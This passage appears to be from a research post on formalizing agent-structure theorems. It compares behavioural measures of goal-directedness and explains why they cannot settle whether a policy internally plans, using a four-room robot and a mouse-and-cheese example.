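In the first column the guarantee disappears, in the second it stays at one half, and in the third it becomes perfect. The function has no joint limit, so the statement Altair seeks would be false for it. Altair allows for this possibility and suggests weaker statements in which only one quantity changes. One lets t grow with δ and n fixed, and it fails for this function. Another raises the required performance, which corresponds to letting δ fall, with t and n fixed. The function satisfies this second statement, but in this case the filter may end up empty.

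The length cap adds another conflict. Altair expects agent structure to increase as the cap comes down, whereas in Wentworth's version of the conjecture, the probability of agent structure approaches 1 as the system gets larger. A larger system has more room for a lookup table. With a trillion bits, a policy could store one binary action for every history of up to 38 binary observations. A cap of that size excludes no table at t = 38, but at t = 1,000 it excludes every table that covers all histories. If the cap grows as fast as 2ᵗ, it never excludes these tables. A theorem about ever larger networks therefore needs an assumption about how much faster the tasks grow than the networks.

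We can infer little about a test of fixed length, even from a well-behaved limit. Consider a policy that plans for its first million steps and follows a fixed routine afterwards. Specifying when it switches takes about 20 bits, so a cap on description length would do little to rule it out. No test shorter than a million steps would reveal the routine. A limit as t → ∞ would, but only if the routine does worse than planning.

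### Putting agent structure on a scale

All of these statements use struct(π), a number between 0 and 1. Altair describes only the two ends of this scale. *Agent* proposes a distance from an ideal agent, but doesn't describe the intermediate values either.

The choice matters as soon as an agent has more than one part. *Agent* lists five parts, which we could score separately. A policy with four perfect parts and no planner has an average score of 0.8, but its minimum and product are both 0. A policy that scores 0.9 on every part has an average and a minimum of 0.9 and a product of 0.59. The two policies are close by the average and far apart by the other two measures. We can also square every score without changing the order of the policies or the ends of the scale. A theorem that struct is above 0, or that it approaches 1, stays true under any such rescaling, but a theorem that it is at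 least 0.7 has no meaning until someone defines the scale. This is a good reason to hope for a limit, despite the problems with the path.

Several existing measures assign numbers to systems, but they use behaviour. The simplest scores how well a model with a given architecture, such as a planner with adjustable goals and skill, predicts what the system does. The score can be the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. A planner and a fixed list of actions may both predict the same system well, so a good score for one isn't evidence against the other.

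*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare the two descriptions. A *device* is a system we describe directly by its outputs for each input, and an *agent* is one we describe by the function it optimizes. The method computes the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. The paper illustrates this with the path of an object in a grid world.

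To make such a comparison in the four-room example, suppose a device is equally likely to be any of the 256 tables that assign one of four routes to each room, and an agent is equally likely to have any of eight goals and pursues it without error. We watch the robot go to the right room for each setting of the lamps. The chance of this is 1/256 if the robot is a device and 1/8 if it is an agent, so if we began with equal odds, the probability that it is an agent is now 32/33, or 97%. Policy D gives the same result, even though it is one of the 256 tables.

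MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. Given a utility function, we take each level of expected utility that a policy could reach and find the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies choose action d in situation s with probability proportional to

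exp(β × expected utility of d in s),

where β measures how rational the policy is. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these models gives to the system's actions, minus the log-probability that random guessing would give them.

In their main example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on its left or right. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. (Scores are in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Doubling the utility function does not change the score, because the best β then halves. A system scores 0 on any utility function that it can't affect.

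The measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, since its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because more decisions provide more evidence. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 19 over a hundred separate choices, while a perfect mouse that makes one choice scores 0.69. To use the measure as a degree of agency between 0 and 1, we would have to divide it by the maximum. When the system's goal is unknown, the measure takes the best score over a class of utility functions. If that class includes functions that reward any pattern of actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, since one of those functions rewards exactly what the policy does.

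*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) measures the distance between a reward function that would make the system's behaviour optimal and the reward function of an ideal agent. Because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, the method first puts each one into a standard form and divides it by its size. Kapelko's ideal agent balances curiosity against keeping control over its surroundings, which is not the ideal Altair or Dovetail has in mind. Kapelko concedes that this definition has "rather weak formal grounds".

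None of these measures can serve as struct in a theorem that derives structure from behaviour, because a measure computed from behaviour gives the same number to any two policies that behave alike. In the four-room example, A, B, C and D all score log 4 (1.39 nats) on goal-directedness, the maximum for a choice among four routes. But struct should be near 1 for an agent and perhaps 0 for a table that copies its actions. A theorem that ended with one of these measures would derive one fact about behaviour from another, and Wentworth gives no credit for that.

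One possible reply is that a length cap might remove the table, so that behaviour determines structure among the remaining policies. But a cap would not separate A from C, which behave alike and have almost the same length. The other is to accept Dennett's view fully and hold that being an agent is nothing more than being predictable as one. The conjecture then needs no proof, but it no longer implies anything about what is inside the policy.

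Behavioural measures could still be useful in the theorem's premise. Altair's performance measure requires choosing a utility function in advance. Measuring goal-directedness with respect to a class of utility functions would relax this requirement, since a policy could qualify by consistently pursuing any goal in the class. The theorem would then apply to the courier who wants to finish early as well as to one who shares the firm's goals.

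### The choices a statement has to make

The existing theorems have dealt with approximation in different ways.

| What the theorem concludes | Regret in the premise | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic policy's choices reveal the transition model | below 1 on every goal up to depth n | every transition |
| A random policy's choices reveal it too | below 1/2 on every goal up to depth 2n + 1 | every transition |
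| The same, from average regret | small on average over the examiner's questions | the average transition |
| A policy's memory keeps histories apart | small on average over pairs of histories and tests | most of the pairs that the tests separate |
| An optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits | none | the average over equally likely environments |

A worst-case premise gives a conclusion about every transition, but trained policies rarely satisfy it. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, every agent failed some goals completely. An average premise is more realistic but leaves gaps, because an average regret of 0.01 is compatible with total failure on 1% of the inputs. The conclusion can also be worst-case or average, and a worst-case standard can be extremely demanding. Kapelko calls a function nearly ideal if it is within ε of the ideal function on every one of n inputs. If values range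 from 0 to M, a random function qualifies with probability (2ε/M)ⁿ. With ε equal to a twentieth of M and only 100 inputs, this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Kapelko rightly attributes the tiny share mostly to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. It shows how strict it is to require closeness on every input, but tells us little about how rare agents are among trained systems.

An average also depends on the inputs it covers. If the 1% of inputs on which a policy fails become 20 times as common outside the test, its regret rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Nayebi's theorem on betting bounds the chance of a wrong bet on a test with a confident answer by δ̄/(q·c(γ)), where q is the share of such tests. With δ̄ = 0.01 and γ = 0.3, the bound is 2.7% if half the tests have a confident answer and 27% if one in twenty does. Nayebi therefore assumes that confident yes and confident no answers each occur with at least some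 minimum frequency. Without this assumption, a policy that always gives the same answer could have very low regret.

We must also specify where a statement allows error, because moving a tolerance from one place to another can loosen it. To turn regret into a rate of wrong choices, we divide by the gap between the options. To turn an error per step into an error over H steps, we multiply by something between √H and H. To turn bits of leakage into a change in probabilities, we take a square root. Each conversion can turn a small number into a large one, so a proof that uses several in a row may start from impressive performance and end with no guarantee.

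A single fault can be accounted for in several ways. The faulty version of policy A ignores its store when both lamps are on. We can say that it matches the idealized robot exactly on three of the four inputs, or that it matches on all inputs with an average error of 0.19 when we swap its store. We can also say that it matches a different idealized robot with no error, because that robot's rules include the exception. To exclude this last description, a theorem has to specify the idealized agent before anyone looks at the policy.
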